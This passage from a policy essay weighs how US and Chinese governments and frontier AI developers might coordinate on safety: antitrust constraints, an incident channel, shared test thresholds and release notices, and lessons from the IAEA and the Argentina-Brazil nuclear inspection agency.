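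A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that bidding on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back any model above a certain capability level until each had adequate safeguards, a court could view this as competitors limiting what they sell. The common limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November carry this risk unless a government imposes or approves them.

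Cooperation on safety methods carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Anthropic and the Energy Department have jointly built software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and Asia Society reports that other developers are receiving the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies could probably share test designs, incident descriptions and warnings about stolen weights similarly. They should not tell each other their launch dates, prices or plans to delay, so each company should send release notices only to its own government.

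Companies may also lobby together for rules that they could not legally agree on among themselves. The employees who signed the letter on pacing the frontier turned to the US government for a similar reason. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The US government can approve agreements that let companies coordinate for a particular purpose and give them a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to approve one for medical suppliers during the pandemic, and officials supervised their meetings. A similar agreement among AI developers could cover joint responses to an attack or a theft. The protection should be narrow, because the leading developers would also profit from an agreement that kept smaller rivals out. It would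 apply only in the United States, and the EU and China have their own competition laws.

### Which measure comes first

The measures depend on one another. A government cannot send a notice about a dangerous model without a threshold for "dangerous", and a capability threshold is of little use unless both sides trust the tests behind it. A warning about stolen weights is useful only if it describes what the model can do, which also requires test results. Alerts require shared incident categories, because without them the recipient may mistake a request for help for a confession.

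This suggests starting with tests, then thresholds, then notices. But comparing tests could take a year, and an AI agent might shut down a power grid in the meantime. The incident channel can start with much less preparation. The governments have already agreed to have one, using it doesn't reveal any models or test questions, and duty officers could use their judgement about what to send until the categories are ready.

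There is a real argument against putting the channel first. Leaders could announce that it had opened, claim success and lose interest in the harder work. Officials might also send so few messages, for lack of agreed categories, that nobody learned to use it. The best protection against both is to begin the technical work at the same time, which is possible because different people would do it. A reasonable order would be:

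1. Open the channel within weeks, with a contact office at each end, a one-page form and a weekly test message. It could carry warnings of stolen weights from the first day.

2. Agree on five or six incident categories over the next few months. Officials could sort the known cases of 2026 separately and then discuss where they disagreed. The Medicare break-in would be a good start, because neither government was the victim.

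3. Meanwhile, have one institute in each country run the trial comparison on an old open-weight model.

4. Use that experience to set a provisional threshold and start release notices. Hosted and open-weight models should come in together, for the sake of reciprocity.

5. Write the minimum standard for protecting weights, then license auditors. This can wait longest, because companies already have reasons to guard their models and the subject is the most sensitive for both intelligence services.

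Lessons from the later steps should lead to changes in the earlier ones. For example, if an AI agent causes an incident with an ability that no test had found, the institutes need a new test and perhaps a lower threshold. Participants in the dialogue could review all the steps every six months and drop any that nobody was using.

### What to borrow from the IAEA

The institution proposed in the September call, which would handle standards, verification and meetings, sounds much like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in July 1957. About three and a half years was quick for diplomacy, but OpenAI took about as long to get from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

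Several of the IAEA's jobs would suit an international AI body. Besides reviewing nuclear security, the IAEA writes safety standards and helps poorer countries train staff. Its emergency centre is on call at all hours to pass on accident notices and requests for help. The agency also sends samples to laboratories in different countries to check that their measurements agree. None of this requires access to military secrets, and an AI body could begin with a directory of contact offices and a library of lessons from incidents. Such a body would meet the September call's demand for help in every region, which a US-China dialogue would not.

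Nuclear inspection is much harder to copy. Inspectors count and weigh nuclear material, compare the result with a country's records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that someone could make into a bomb. Inspectors cannot weigh an AI model. AI chips are a closer match to nuclear material because they are physical objects from a small number of manufacturers. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but the count would not tell them what a model there could do, or whether someone was running a stolen copy elsewhere.

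The political bargain behind nuclear inspection does not transfer to frontier AI either. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, kept their weapons and open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. For frontier AI, these are the two countries that most need inspection, and most of what inspectors would want to see belongs to private companies.

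A smaller nuclear body may be a better model for the long run. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had long suspected each other of seeking a bomb, created a joint agency to inspect their nuclear sites. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and the two countries later brought in the IAEA too. Both had already stopped competing for a bomb, which made inspection much easier to accept. The United States and China are still competing for the lead in AI, so for some years a joint agency could do little more than run the channel, compare tests and update the common definitions.
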